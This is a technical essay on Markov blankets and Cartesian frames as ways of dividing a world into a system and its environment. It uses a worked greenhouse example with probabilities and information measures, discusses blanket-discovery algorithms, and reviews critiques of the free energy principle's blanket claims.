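# Markov blankets and Cartesian frames: how to divide a world into a system and its environment, and what depends on the division

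## What it means to divide a world into a system and its environment

In the theory of agents, a decomposition divides a modelled world into a system and its environment, sometimes with a boundary layer between them. The system may be a cell, a thermostat, a person or a firm, and people call it an agent when it pursues a goal. Markov blankets and Cartesian frames are two formal tools for making such divisions. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, given their values, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. A Cartesian frame is a table in which the rows are an agent's options, the columns are the states of an environment, and the entries are the resulting worlds.

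Most worlds can be divided into a system and its environment in more than one way, so anyone who uses these tools must ask how to choose the boundary and what depends on the choice. Moving the boundary doesn't change the temperature on a thermometer, but it may change what the agent is able to do.

### Why an agent needs a line around it

Saying that a thermostat acts on a room assumes a division between the parts that belong to the thermostat and the parts that belong to the room. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) lists such a boundary as the first of four conditions for agency, drawn largely from earlier work in biology and cognitive science. An agent has a boundary that makes it an individual, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts its behaviour in light of them. The boundary has to come first because whether an action came from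 within the agent depends on what counts as part of the agent.

Abel and colleagues give examples in which the boundary between a system and its environment can be drawn in more than one place. In one, from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person feels their way with a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In another, a learning program processes its observations through a neural network. One boundary includes the random number generator and every layer of the network, while another includes only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues conclude that nearly all agents admit many plausible boundaries, and the examples support this. The paper also makes the stronger claim that the choice among these boundaries is arbitrary, for which it gives a philosophical argument but no formal proof.

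Formal theories of rational choice mostly take the division between system and environment as given. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, observe that acts are basic in decision theory, which evaluates them only once someone has supplied the set of acts. Reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, also starts from something given, an interface. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, define an interface as a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, each with at least two members. One can then model how observations depend on actions (the environment), how actions depend on observations (the agent), or the joint process, which is the stream of actions and observations that the two produce together without outside input.

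These models can differ enormously in size. In an example from the same paper, the environment is a hidden coin. One action tosses the coin, the other leaves it alone, and each observation is a noisy reading of which side is up. Predicting this environment under every possible sequence of actions takes infinitely many states, because longer runs of leaving the coin alone keep producing new degrees of confidence about which side is up. But if the coin is attached to a controller that never leaves it alone for more than two steps before tossing it again, a finite number of states is enough to predict the joint process. The model of the environment is larger because it also covers sequences of actions that this controller never takes. That information comes from the choice to separate the environment from the controller, since no record of what actually happened contains it.

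A system is easy to separate from its environment when an engineer has built the interface between them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy is a robot who lives inside the world she is trying to improve, is made of the same pieces as the rest of it, and has no well-defined input and output channels. If another robot runs the same code and has had the same experiences, whether Emmy's decision determines one robot's action or both depends on how she draws the boundary around "herself".

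### What physics leaves open

The laws of physics don't mark the boundary between a system and its environment. Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, explains that if the laws are the same everywhere, they are the same in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that doesn't, so nothing in them singles out the first. The two volumes still differ, and Biehl notes that the one containing a human is usually far more dangerous. Biehl treats the nature of this difference as an open question to study in small artificial universes with uniform laws.

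The physicist Carlo Rovelli treats the division between a system and its environment as part of how we describe events. In *Agency in Physics* (2020), he argues that agency is a way of describing events, and that the agent is the point where a description stops tracing the physical links backwards. For example, a gas heats up when a hand on a piston compresses it, or when wind pushes a mass of air down a mountainside. In a study of the gas, both the hand and the wind are agents, because the study ignores what moved them. Rovelli also uses "agent" in a narrower sense, for systems such as humans, whose inner workings are too complex for us to reconstruct.

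Dynamical systems theory describes the same division in different terms. The agent and its environment are each a system with inputs that vary over time, and together they form one system that runs without outside input. According to *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026), this combined system can in principle be partitioned in any way, whether or not the parts have nervous systems.

Biehl and Rovelli agree that a world's laws don't label which parts are the system and which are the environment. In Rovelli's wide sense, a boundary depends on the interests of whoever is describing the world, while Biehl looks for something in the dynamics that would single out certain regions. The two views are compatible, because uniform laws can produce patterns that differ from place to place, and a boundary might follow one of these patterns, such as statistical independence.

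### A greenhouse, as a probability model and a causal graph

A probability model consists of a list of variables and a probability for every combination of their values. For example, a model of a greenhouse with a heater could have four variables: the weather is cold or warm, the sensor reading is "cold" or "warm", the controller is set to heat or to idle, and the heater is on or off. That makes sixteen combinations. A fifth variable, comfort, adds no combinations because the weather and the heater determine it. The greenhouse is comfortable exactly when the heater is on in cold weather or off in warm weather.

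A causal graph shows which variables influence which. An arrow from X to Y means that an intervention on X changes the distribution of Y, whereas an intervention on Y leaves X as it was; *A causal framework for the drivers of animal social network structure* has this reading of the arrow. X is then a parent of Y, and Y a child of X. The graph of the greenhouse is:

weather → sensor reading → controller → heater → comfort ← weather

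Cold and warm weather are equally likely. Each of the first three arrows copies correctly with probability 0.9, so cold weather, for example, gives the reading "cold" with that probability. The joint probability of all the variables in such a graph is the product of each variable's probability given its parents (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026, *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*). Cold weather with every copy correct therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.3645. The greenhouse is comfortable when the heater matches the weather, which happens if no copy fails or if exactly two do, since the second error undoes the first. The probability of this is 0.729 + 0.027 = 0.756.

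| Weather | Heater | Comfort | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | on | comfortable | 0.378 |
| cold | off | uncomfortable | 0.122 |
| warm | on | uncomfortable | 0.122 |
| warm | off | comfortable | 0.378 |

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who knows the third, learning either one gives no further information about the other. In symbols, P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). The weather and the controller are related, and their values correspond 82 per cent of the time. But for someone who already knows the sensor reading, learning the weather doesn't help in guessing the controller's setting, because the setting depends only on the reading and chance.

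Conditional mutual information turns this yes-or-no property into a quantity. Write H(X) for the entropy of X, the average uncertainty about its value; for a fair coin it is one bit. Then

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Z, Y),

which is the uncertainty about X that Y still removes from someone who knows Z. The quantity is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z, as *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence* (2026) sets out. Between weather and controller there are 0.32 bits of mutual information to begin with, and zero given the sensor reading.

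Learning the value of one variable can make two others more dependent. Comfort is a collider, a joint effect of two variables, here the heater and the weather. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), from the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, explains that two independent causes become dependent once their joint effect is known, because ruling out one makes the other more likely. Suppose a coin toss set the heater, so that heater and weather shared no information. Someone who heard that the greenhouse was uncomfortable and found the heater off could still conclude that it was cold outside. In the actual greenhouse, heater and weather already share about 0.20 bits through the sensor and the controller, and knowing the comfort raises this to one bit. Adding a variable to a boundary can therefore stop it from separating the system from its environment.

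### Splitting objects and splitting states

All of this started from a list of variables. Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference, which recovers causal order from statistics, also takes such a list as given, and Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, points out how much depends on that assumption. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may then reason correctly from the wrong variables. Drawing a boundary carries the same risk, which is why Garrabrant draws a distinction in the essay *Boundaries vs Frames*.

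One way to divide a world into an agent and its environment is to partition its objects, such as atoms, into those that belong to the agent and those that don't. If r is the set of all objects, then r = a ⊔ e, where a contains the agent's objects, e contains the rest, and ⊔ denotes a union of sets that do not overlap. The other way is to factorise the set of states the world can be in. If S is that set, then S = A × E, where each state of the world is a pair of one agent state from A and one environment state from E.

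Every partition of the objects into two groups gives a factorisation of the world's states. Each object has its own set of possible states, and a state of the world assigns one to each object. Every state of the world therefore consists of an assignment for the first group and an assignment for the second. If the controller and the heater are the agent, the agent has four states, the environment of weather and sensor has four, and the sixteen pairs of agent and environment states are the states of the greenhouse.

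Not every factorisation comes from sorting components, as the weather and the heater show. Together they have four joint states. On Garrabrant's definition, a factorisation is a set of questions such that every combination of answers fits exactly one state. Apart from the trivial case of a single question that asks which state it is, a set of four states has three factorisations. Here, each consists of two of the questions "is it cold?", "is the heater on?" and "is it comfortable?", since any two answers determine the third. Weather with heater is a sorting of components. Weather with comfort is also a factorisation, but no component or group of components in the greenhouse is its comfort factor, because comfort is a relation between the heater and the weather.

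The odd-looking factorisation describes an agent with two options, to heat when it is cold or to heat when it is warm. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* has a similar case of someone who can see whether it is raining. That person's basic options might be to carry an umbrella or leave it behind, or to carry it only in rain or only in sun, and neither description is more basic in the theory. Which factorisations look natural depends on which objects we list at the start. If we had listed comfort instead of the heater, weather and comfort would be an ordinary partition.

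The drawback of the extra generality is that it allows many useless divisions. The greenhouse's four components, leaving comfort aside, split into two groups in seven ways. For a set of sixteen states, Garrabrant gives the number of factorisations as 181,880,899,201, of which about 18.4 billion have exactly two factors. Nearly all of them group the states in ways that nobody would have a use for. Independence in a factorisation requires only that every combination of values be possible. All four combinations of weather and heater can occur, which is enough for S = A × E, even though the two variables are correlated.

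Garrabrant accepts this drawback because the world does not come already divided into objects. Atoms can be used to draw a boundary around a physical organism, but they help little with a gene, a meme or an algorithm, or with an organism that its environment is predicting. Andrew Critch, whose own work on boundaries prompted the essay, replied that the word "boundary" should cover such cases too. Critch thinks that social boundaries seldom follow the particles but can often be expressed as Markov blankets in a more abstract space. Garrabrant agreed, and has also given up hope of finding the one true underlying factorisation, which was largely the aim of the work on factored sets. Garrabrant now expects to need several frames at once, with no single factorisation underlying them all.

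Real boundaries also tend to have some thickness. A cell has a membrane, and the membrane's state constrains both sides. Critch writes such a case as V × B × E, where V is the inside, B the boundary and E the environment. Garrabrant treats the layer as part of both sides, with the condition that once its state is fixed, every remaining possibility inside is compatible with every remaining possibility outside. In the greenhouse, the sensor reading is the obvious candidate for such a layer, with the weather on one side and the controller and heater on the other.

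## Finding a Markov blanket in a fixed set of variables

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with probabilities, as Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues explain in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* (2022). To estimate one variable in a large model, a program needs to know only the values of the variables in that variable's blanket.

Liu and Liu (2018), in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, state the definition for an inside of any size. Let V be the set of all variables in the model and T the inside. A set M of other variables is a Markov blanket of T if

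T ⊥ (V \ M \ T) | M,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and \ means "without". The outside is whatever belongs to neither T nor M.

All the variables other than T always form a blanket of T, because no other variables remain outside it. The interesting blankets are the minimal ones, which stop being blankets if any variable is removed. Pearl calls a minimal blanket a Markov boundary, but Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026) note in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* that people commonly use "Markov blanket" to mean the minimal one.

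### Reading a blanket from a causal graph

In a causal graph with no loops and no hidden variables, a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents together form a Markov blanket for it. The parents and children are included because they are the variable's direct causes and effects. The children's other parents are included because each shared child is a collider, and conditioning on a collider can make its parents dependent.

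Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate this with a burglar alarm, adapted from Pearl. A burglar or the neighbour's cat may cause movement in the house, and either movement or a power surge sets off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" contains the burglar and the cat (its parents), the alarm (its child) and the power surge (the alarm's other parent). The alarm is in the blanket because movement affects it directly. The surge must be included too because the alarm is a collider, so knowing the alarm's state makes the surge informative about movement.

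The same reasoning shows why the rule doesn't need to include any other variables. Information from the rest of the graph can reach a variable through its parents, through its children, or through a child from that child's other parents. Knowing the parents blocks the first route. Knowing the children blocks the second but opens the third, which is blocked by also knowing the children's other parents.

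### Three insides in the greenhouse

The controller's parent is the sensor reading and its child is the heater, which has no other parent. The controller's blanket is therefore the reading and the heater. When the inside has several variables, its blanket is the union of their blankets, minus the variables themselves. For example, the inside might be the controller and the heater. The heater's own blanket is the controller, comfort and the weather, because the controller is its parent, comfort is its child, and the weather is comfort's other parent. Adding the controller's blanket and removing the controller and the heater leaves the reading, comfort and the weather.

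| Inside | Blanket from the graph rule | Left outside |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | reading, heater | weather, comfort |
| Reading and controller | weather, heater | comfort |
| Controller and heater | reading, comfort, weather | nothing |

The blanket in the last row satisfies the definition trivially, because no outside variable is left that could violate it. Bruineberg and colleagues make a similar complaint about some early brain models by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, which sort all unknowns into three groups. The blanket of each group is then the other two, and it's unclear what the concept adds. The blanket in the middle row is only slightly less trivial. Comfort is outside, but the weather and the heater determine it completely, so it couldn't carry any further information. Only the controller's blanket amounts to a substantial claim about the greenhouse, namely that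 once the reading and the heater are known, the weather gives no further information about the controller.

The numbers bear this claim out. The controller is equally likely to be on "heat" or "idle", which is one bit of uncertainty. Its setting suits the weather 82 per cent of the time, so someone who knows the weather still has

−0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 = 0.680 bits

of uncertainty about it. The controller and the weather therefore share 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits.

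For someone who knows the reading and the heater, they share nothing. The joint probability of the four variables is

P(weather) × P(reading | weather) × P(controller | reading) × P(heater | controller).

The first two factors don't involve the controller, and the last two don't involve the weather. With the reading and the heater fixed, the product splits into one part for the weather and one for the controller, so the two are independent. Suppose the reading is "cold" and the heater is on. The setting "heat" has weight 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and "idle" has 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the probability of "heat" is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, whether the weather is cold or warm.

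Now suppose someone knows only whether the greenhouse is comfortable. Comfort by itself says nothing about the controller, since the greenhouse is comfortable 75.6 per cent of the time under either setting, and the uncertainty stays at one bit. If this person also learns the weather, they can work out whether the heater is on, and that is strong evidence about the controller:

| Greenhouse | Probability | Chance that the controller's setting suits the weather | Uncertainty left |
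|---|---|---|---|
| comfortable | 0.756 | (0.82 × 0.9) / 0.756 = 0.976 | 0.162 bits |
| uncomfortable | 0.244 | (0.82 × 0.1) / 0.244 = 0.336 | 0.921 bits |

The average uncertainty left is 0.756 × 0.162 + 0.244 × 0.921 = 0.347 bits, so given comfort, the controller and the weather share 1 − 0.347 = 0.653 bits, about twice what they share when nothing else is known. Conditioning on comfort can also undo an existing separation. The controller and the weather share no information given the reading alone, but they share about 0.09 bits given both the reading and comfort.

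This can't happen to a complete blanket. If the inside is independent of everything outside taken together, given the blanket, then moving some of the outside into the blanket leaves the inside independent of the rest. Adding comfort does harm here because the reading alone isn't a blanket of the controller, since it leaves out the heater. Adding comfort to a blanket made of the reading and the heater would be unnecessary but harmless.

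### When there is more than one minimal blanket

Suppose the greenhouse has two copies of the sensor that always show the same reading, and the controller takes its input from the first. The graph rule puts the first sensor in the controller's blanket, but the heater together with either sensor is a minimal blanket of the controller, because each sensor's reading determines the other's. No record of the variables' values, however long, could reveal which sensor the controller uses.

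Liu and Liu call two variables information equivalent if each carries information about the target but neither adds any once the other is known. They prove that the intersection property can fail only when there are such pairs (or sets) of variables. Under this property, if X is independent of Y given Z and W, and independent of W given Z and Y, then X is independent of Y and W together given Z. When the property holds, the variables shared by two blankets also form a blanket, and *Decoupled Causal Discovery* (2026) uses this to give a short proof that the minimal blanket is unique. In the twin-sensor example, the heater forms a blanket with either sensor, but the heater alone, which is all the two blankets share, isn't a blanket.

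The intersection property always holds if every combination of values has a positive probability. The original greenhouse doesn't meet this condition even with one sensor, because the greenhouse can't be uncomfortable with the heater on in cold weather. Any two of weather, heater and comfort determine the third. The reading and controller together therefore have three minimal blankets: weather and heater, weather and comfort, or heater and comfort. The controller alone has a second minimal blanket, consisting of the reading, the weather and comfort. It is larger than the first but still minimal, because removing any member would stop it from being a blanket. If comfort also depended a little on chance, so that every combination could occur, only the minimal blankets from the graph rule would remain.

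Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proves uniqueness for a case that the older theorem doesn't cover, where the target is an exact function of the other variables (the inputs). Some combinations of target and inputs are then impossible, so Simas requires only that every combination of inputs be possible. Under this condition, the target has exactly one minimal blanket, which contains each input that can change the target while the other inputs stay fixed.

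The proof combines two states into a third. Suppose that I and J are sets of inputs that each determine the target, and that two states agree on the inputs I and J share. The third state copies the first on I and the second everywhere else. It therefore agrees with the second on all of J, so all three states have the same target value. This shows that the shared inputs are enough to determine the target. The proof requires the third state to be possible, which it may not be if two inputs are always equal.

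The result applies to comfort in the greenhouse because all sixteen combinations of weather, reading, controller and heater can occur. Of these four variables, only the weather and the heater can change comfort when the other three are held fixed, so together they are its only minimal Markov blanket.

The number of variables needed can depend a good deal on which combinations of values count as possible. Simas examined a program that recognises handwritten digits from sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all of the program's answers on 510 test images. When Simas allowed every combination of block values, the smallest sufficient set had fifteen blocks.

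### Finding a blanket from data

Often the graph is unknown, and only a table of recorded values is available. One common way to find the blanket is to run a series of conditional-independence tests. For example, the grow-and-shrink algorithm, which Lee and colleagues take from Margaritis and Thrun, starts with an empty candidate blanket. It keeps adding variables that depend on the target given the current candidate, until none remain. It then removes any member that is independent of the target given the remaining members.

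Suppose the target is the controller and the tests make no mistakes. If the algorithm tries the weather first, it adds the weather, which shares 0.320 bits with the controller. It then adds the reading and the heater, and rejects comfort. In the shrinking phase it drops the weather, which leaves the reading and the heater. But if it tries comfort straight after the weather, it adds comfort and the reading, and the heater then gives no further information about the controller. The algorithm ends with the controller's other minimal blanket, so which one it finds depends on the order of the tests.

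When comfort is the target, the algorithm wrongly returns an empty blanket. Comfort is independent of the weather, the reading, the controller and the heater, each taken singly, so the algorithm never adds a variable. Yet comfort and the weather share 0.80 bits of information given the state of the heater. The greenhouse violates an assumption called faithfulness, which requires every independence in the probabilities to follow from the shape of the graph.

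Exact violations are rare, since most small changes to the probabilities destroy them. If the weather were cold 60 per cent of the time, the greenhouse would be comfortable 82 per cent of the time with the heater on and 67 per cent with it off, and a long enough record would reveal the link. Short records are a bigger problem, because they can hide a real dependence. Lee and colleagues tried grow-and-shrink on a model in which an output usually indicates whether exactly one of three coin tosses came up 1. The algorithm recovered only 28 per cent of the output's blanket from 100 samples, but all of it from 1,000.

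Their own algorithm also looks for dependences that appear only when one or two further variables are known. When it could use two, it recovered the whole blanket from 100 samples. But each extra variable splits the data into smaller groups, which weakens the tests. On two standard benchmark networks whose variables take many values, looking for pairs gave worse results than looking for single variables, even with 5,000 samples, and was up to a few hundred times slower than older methods.

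Another approach searches for the smallest set of variables that leaves the least uncertainty about the target. *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (2026) proves that this set is the minimal blanket if faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes. For the controller, knowing the reading cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, and also knowing the heater cuts it to 0.258 bits. Adding the weather and comfort doesn't reduce it further.

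Estimates from real data are noisier than these figures. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so chance variation in a finite sample tends to push the estimate above zero even when two variables are independent. The analyst therefore has to choose a threshold above which to treat the variables as dependent. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, regard the assumption that these test decisions are correct as the most fragile in this kind of work. A false alarm adds a link that doesn't exist, while a missed dependence removes a real one and can cause errors in later steps that rely on the result.

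### Hidden variables and feedback loops

The graph rule changes if some variables are not recorded. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) groups the recorded variables into districts, whose members are connected by chains of hidden common causes. A variable's blanket then contains the rest of its district, the districts of its children, and the parents of all these districts.

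If nobody records the weather in the greenhouse, the reading and comfort have a hidden common cause, so they form a district. The heater's blanket changes from the controller, comfort and the weather to the controller, comfort and the reading. The reading has no direct link to the heater. But if the greenhouse is comfortable and the reading was "cold", the heater is probably on, and the reading and comfort together are still some evidence of this even for someone who knows the controller's setting. The reading and controller together had the weather and the heater as a blanket, but now they have only a trivial one, consisting of the heater and comfort. A blanket is always relative to a list of variables, and shortening the list can add variables to the blanket that the full graph would have left out.

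Feedback loops enlarge blankets in a similar way. If the heater is close enough to warm the sensor, the reading affects the controller, the controller affects the heater, and the heater affects the reading. Xiang shows that the whole loop in such a graph acts as a unit if the equations describing each loop have exactly one solution. A variable's blanket then contains the rest of its loop, the loop's parents, the variable's children and any loops they belong to, and the parents of those children and loops. The controller's blanket, previously the reading and the heater, now also includes the weather, because in a loop, knowing the reading no longer guarantees that the controller is independent of what affects the reading.

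The loop appears because the model has a single variable for the heater at all times. With a separate variable for each moment, the heater's state at one moment affects the reading a minute later, and the arrows form no loop. But a blanket then has to either separate whole histories or hold at a single instant.

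## Markov blankets in systems that change over time

When a system changes over time, a boundary can separate its inside from its outside in two senses. If the boundary is a path blanket, someone who knows its whole history learns nothing more about the history of the inside by also learning the history of the outside. If it is a steady-state blanket, the inside and the outside at a given instant are independent given the boundary's state at that instant. The steady state is the system's long-run distribution, in which the variables keep changing but the probabilities of their values stay the same.

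The free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience that relies heavily on Markov blankets, was for years about steady-state blankets. But the equations of motion it starts from lead more naturally to path blankets, which a system can have without having a steady-state blanket.

### Internal, sensory, active and external states

*A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) starts from the idea that a thing must have internal states that are statistically separate from external states. The boundary between them consists of sensory states, which internal states do not influence, and active states, which external states do not influence.

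Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, write out the equations of motion behind this partition. Each group of states changes at a rate that depends only on the groups in brackets, plus random noise:

d(external)/dt = f₁(external, sensory, active) + noise

d(sensory)/dt = f₂(external, sensory, active) + noise

d(active)/dt = f₃(sensory, active, internal) + noise

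d(internal)/dt = f₄(sensory, active, internal) + noise

Internal and external states don't appear in each other's equations, so neither group influences the other directly. In the greenhouse, the weather is external, the sensor reading is sensory, the controller is internal and the heater is active. The heater can warm the sensor, but the controller can affect the sensor only through the heater. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) treats a bacterium's surface as its sensory states and the protein filaments beneath the surface as its active states.

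Friston also claims that internal states encode beliefs about external ones. Given a steady-state blanket, each boundary state has a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. An observer can treat that internal state as representing the distribution, and describe internal changes as belief updates. Besides a blanket, this requires a one-to-one correspondence between the most likely internal states and the most likely external states, and the argument has to exclude certain "solenoidal" flows, which carry a system around its states without changing their probabilities. The original argument was also meant to show that the encoded belief matches the true distribution, but Biehl and colleagues proved that the two can differ by any amount. In later versions, the belief is attached to the most likely internal state given the boundary. That state is a function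 of the boundary alone, so it's unclear why the belief should be attributed to the internal states. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, add that the average rate of change, which the theory describes, is a poor guide to how the most likely states actually change. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept this result but deny that the principle ever depended on equating the two, and blame misleading notation in earlier papers.

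### Why the equations give a path blanket

If each variable has a separate copy for each short time step, the causal graph has no loops and the usual graph rules apply. An external state has arrows only to external and sensory states at the next step, and an internal state has arrows only to internal and active states. Every route between the outside and the inside therefore passes through the boundary. Knowing the boundary's history blocks all of these routes, because no boundary state is a collider with one parent outside and the other inside.

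The distinction between sensory and active states matters because a boundary variable that both the inside and the outside influenced would be a collider, and knowing its history could make the two sides dependent.

In *The Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics of Markov Interacting Particles* (July 2026), Sakthivadivel proves the result in continuous time for a slightly narrower set of equations, in which only active states act on the outside and only sensory states act on the inside. The proof requires the noise in the four groups to be independent, and the inside and outside to start out independent given the boundary's starting state. The second condition is needed because a record of the boundary can't screen off a link that existed before the record began.

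### A chain that leaks

Three variables are enough to show that a path blanket may not be a steady-state blanket:

dz = −z dt + noise

db = (z − b) dt + noise

ds = (b − s) dt + noise

In a greenhouse, z could be the outdoor temperature, b the temperature of a slow sensor and s the controller's running average of the sensor's temperature, all measured as deviations from their long-run means. The outdoor temperature tends to return to its mean, the sensor tends towards the outdoor temperature, and the running average tends towards the sensor. Time is measured in hours, and the noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 2 per hour. The outdoor temperature affects the controller only through the sensor.

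In the steady state, the average of a product such as zb stays constant. According to the equations, this average changes at the rate E[z²] − 2E[zb]. Since z has a variance of 1, the covariance of z and b must be 1/2. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Covariance | z | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/2 | 3/2 | 7/8 |
| s | 1/4 | 7/8 | 15/8 |

The general form of this calculation is the Lyapunov equation, JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2Γ = 0, where J contains the couplings, Σ the covariances and 2Γ the noise variances. Because the system is linear with Gaussian noise, z and s are independent given b exactly when their covariance given b is zero. But

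cov(z, s | b) = 1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8) / (3/2) = −1/24 ≈ −0.042.

This corresponds to a partial correlation of about −0.039, so b isn't a steady-state blanket. A boundary's leakage is the dependence it fails to remove. The leakage here is small, since z and s share about 0.024 bits when b is unknown and 0.001 bits given b. Knowing the sensor's current temperature therefore removes about 95 per cent of the dependence.

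The leakage is negative because the same sensor temperature can have different histories. If the sensor is at its mean now and it's warm outside, the sensor has probably been rising, and the running average still includes the earlier, colder values. With the outdoor temperature one degree above its mean, the sensor's expected temperature h hours ago was −0.2 h e^(−h) degrees, which is lowest one hour ago, at −0.07. The running average weights the temperature from h hours ago by e^(−h). Adding up these weighted temperatures puts the expected running average 0.05 degrees below its mean.

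The dependence disappears if someone knows the sensor's whole past, because that already shows whether its temperature has been rising or falling. The covariance of z and s shrinks from −0.042 to −0.013 if they know just the sensor's temperature now and an hour ago.

Sakthivadivel proves a general version of this. Different histories of a boundary can end in the same present state, and each history implies something about the current states of the inside and the outside. A path blanket is also a blanket at that instant exactly when these two implications are uncorrelated across all such histories. In the chain they are correlated, since a rising sensor reading suggests both a warm outside and a low running average.

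### Symmetric coupling

The leakage disappears if neighbouring variables influence each other equally:

dz = (−z + b/2) dt + noise

db = (−b + z/2 + s/2) dt + noise

ds = (−s + b/2) dt + noise

These could be the temperatures of three rooms in a row that exchange heat with their neighbours, with the two end rooms also losing heat to the outdoors. With the same noise as before, the steady-state probability of a combination of temperatures is proportional to e^(−E), where

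E = (z² + b² + s² − zb − bs)/2.

E has no term containing both z and s. With b fixed, the probability therefore splits into a factor for z and a factor for s, so the two are exactly independent. If b is not fixed, their correlation is 1/3.

In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) explain why this holds more generally. At thermodynamic equilibrium, each transition happens as often as its reverse, and an energy function like E gives the steady-state distribution. If the inside and outside interact only through the boundary, and all interactions are between pairs of variables, the energy is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the inside and the boundary and one that depends on the outside and the boundary, so the steady-state blanket is exact.

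But the row of rooms has no path blanket, because both end rooms push on the middle one, which makes it a collider.

| | One-way chain | Symmetric chain |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of z and s | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Partial correlation given the current b | −0.039 | 0 |
| Independent given the whole history of b? | yes | no |

A boundary with two layers can be both kinds of blanket. If four rooms in a row exchange heat in the same way, the two middle rooms form a path blanket as well as a steady-state one, because each has only one neighbour outside the boundary.

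### How often systems have both

Biehl and colleagues proved that a system can have the equations of motion in Friston's partition without having a steady-state blanket, and vice versa. They used linear systems with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. In one example, every influence that the partition allows has a strength of −2/3, and the forbidden ones are absent. The external and internal variables still have a partial correlation of about 0.15 given both boundary variables, roughly four times as large as in the one-way chain. In another example, the internal and external variables influence each other directly with a strength of about −0.08, but the effects cancel out and the steady-state blanket is exact. A test for a steady-state blanket can therefore miss a direct influence, and the absence of direct influence doesn't guarantee a steady-state blanket.

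Aguilera and colleagues studied how common the problem is in linear systems with weak couplings, by expanding the steady state in powers of the coupling strength. Friston's equations give a steady-state blanket to first order. At second order, leakage appears wherever a boundary variable acts on both the inside and the outside, unless several such contributions cancel. A one-way loop, from external to sensory to internal to active and back to external, avoids this second-order leakage, but stronger couplings generally make it leak too. The one-way chain behaves similarly. Halving both of its couplings shrinks the covariance given b from −0.042 to −0.0035.

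The restriction on solenoidal flows is even harder to meet. Aguilera and colleagues found that, to leading order, it requires that active states have no direct effect on the outside, that sensory states have no direct effect on the inside, and that the remaining influences between groups be symmetric. Biehl and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. Under a strict version of the restriction, the four groups form a row in which the outside interacts directly only with the sensory states, and the inside only with the active states. This arrangement, which is also that of the four rooms, has an exact blanket, but its sensory states can't directly affect the inside, so the name "sensory" doesn't fit them well. Living things also tend to have asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings, so the symmetry requirement is a serious limitation for a theory of life.

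Aguilera and colleagues tested two nonlinear systems in their 2022 paper. One consisted of two copies of the Lorenz system, a three-variable model known for its chaotic behaviour, joined through one variable in each. Friston and others had earlier replaced this system's steady-state distribution with a Gaussian approximation and found a blanket, which they claimed only for the approximation. Aguilera and colleagues simulated ten million trajectories without the approximation and found that the inside and the outside remained dependent given the two joining variables. In a control run with the copies disconnected, the estimated dependence was close to zero. The test shows that the Gaussian approximation can hide dependence between the inside and the outside.

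The other system was a network of six units, each either up or down. Each unit's state depends on the previous states of the units that influence it, and the network is small enough to calculate its steady state exactly. There was no leakage when the couplings were equal and symmetric. Across 10,000 networks with random asymmetric couplings, leakage tended to grow with entropy production, which measures how different the system would look if time ran backwards.

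This link between entropy production and leakage is only a tendency. Sakthivadivel points out that two unconnected processes can each circulate steadily, far from equilibrium, and remain independent of each other. An equilibrium system can also leak through a proposed boundary if its energy function links the inside directly to the outside.

### Sparse coupling and large systems

In their 2020 paper, Friston, Da Costa and Parr reply to an earlier version of the critique by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai. They agree that neither condition implies the other, and answer that the free energy principle applies only to systems that satisfy both. They describe a family of such systems, in which no solenoidal flow couples the external and sensory states to the active and internal ones. This restriction makes the theory consistent on this point, but it means that a physical boundary doesn't guarantee a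 steady-state blanket. How much of biology the theory covers then depends on how common these systems are.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, tried to answer that question for systems with Gaussian steady states. They report "general agreement" with the critics that missing influences don't usually guarantee a blanket, and derive the exact condition under which missing influences do guarantee one. In a linear system, the condition is that a sum must be zero for every pair of one external and one internal variable. Each term in the sum is the product of the solenoidal coupling between the external variable and some other variable, and the statistical link between that other variable and the internal one.

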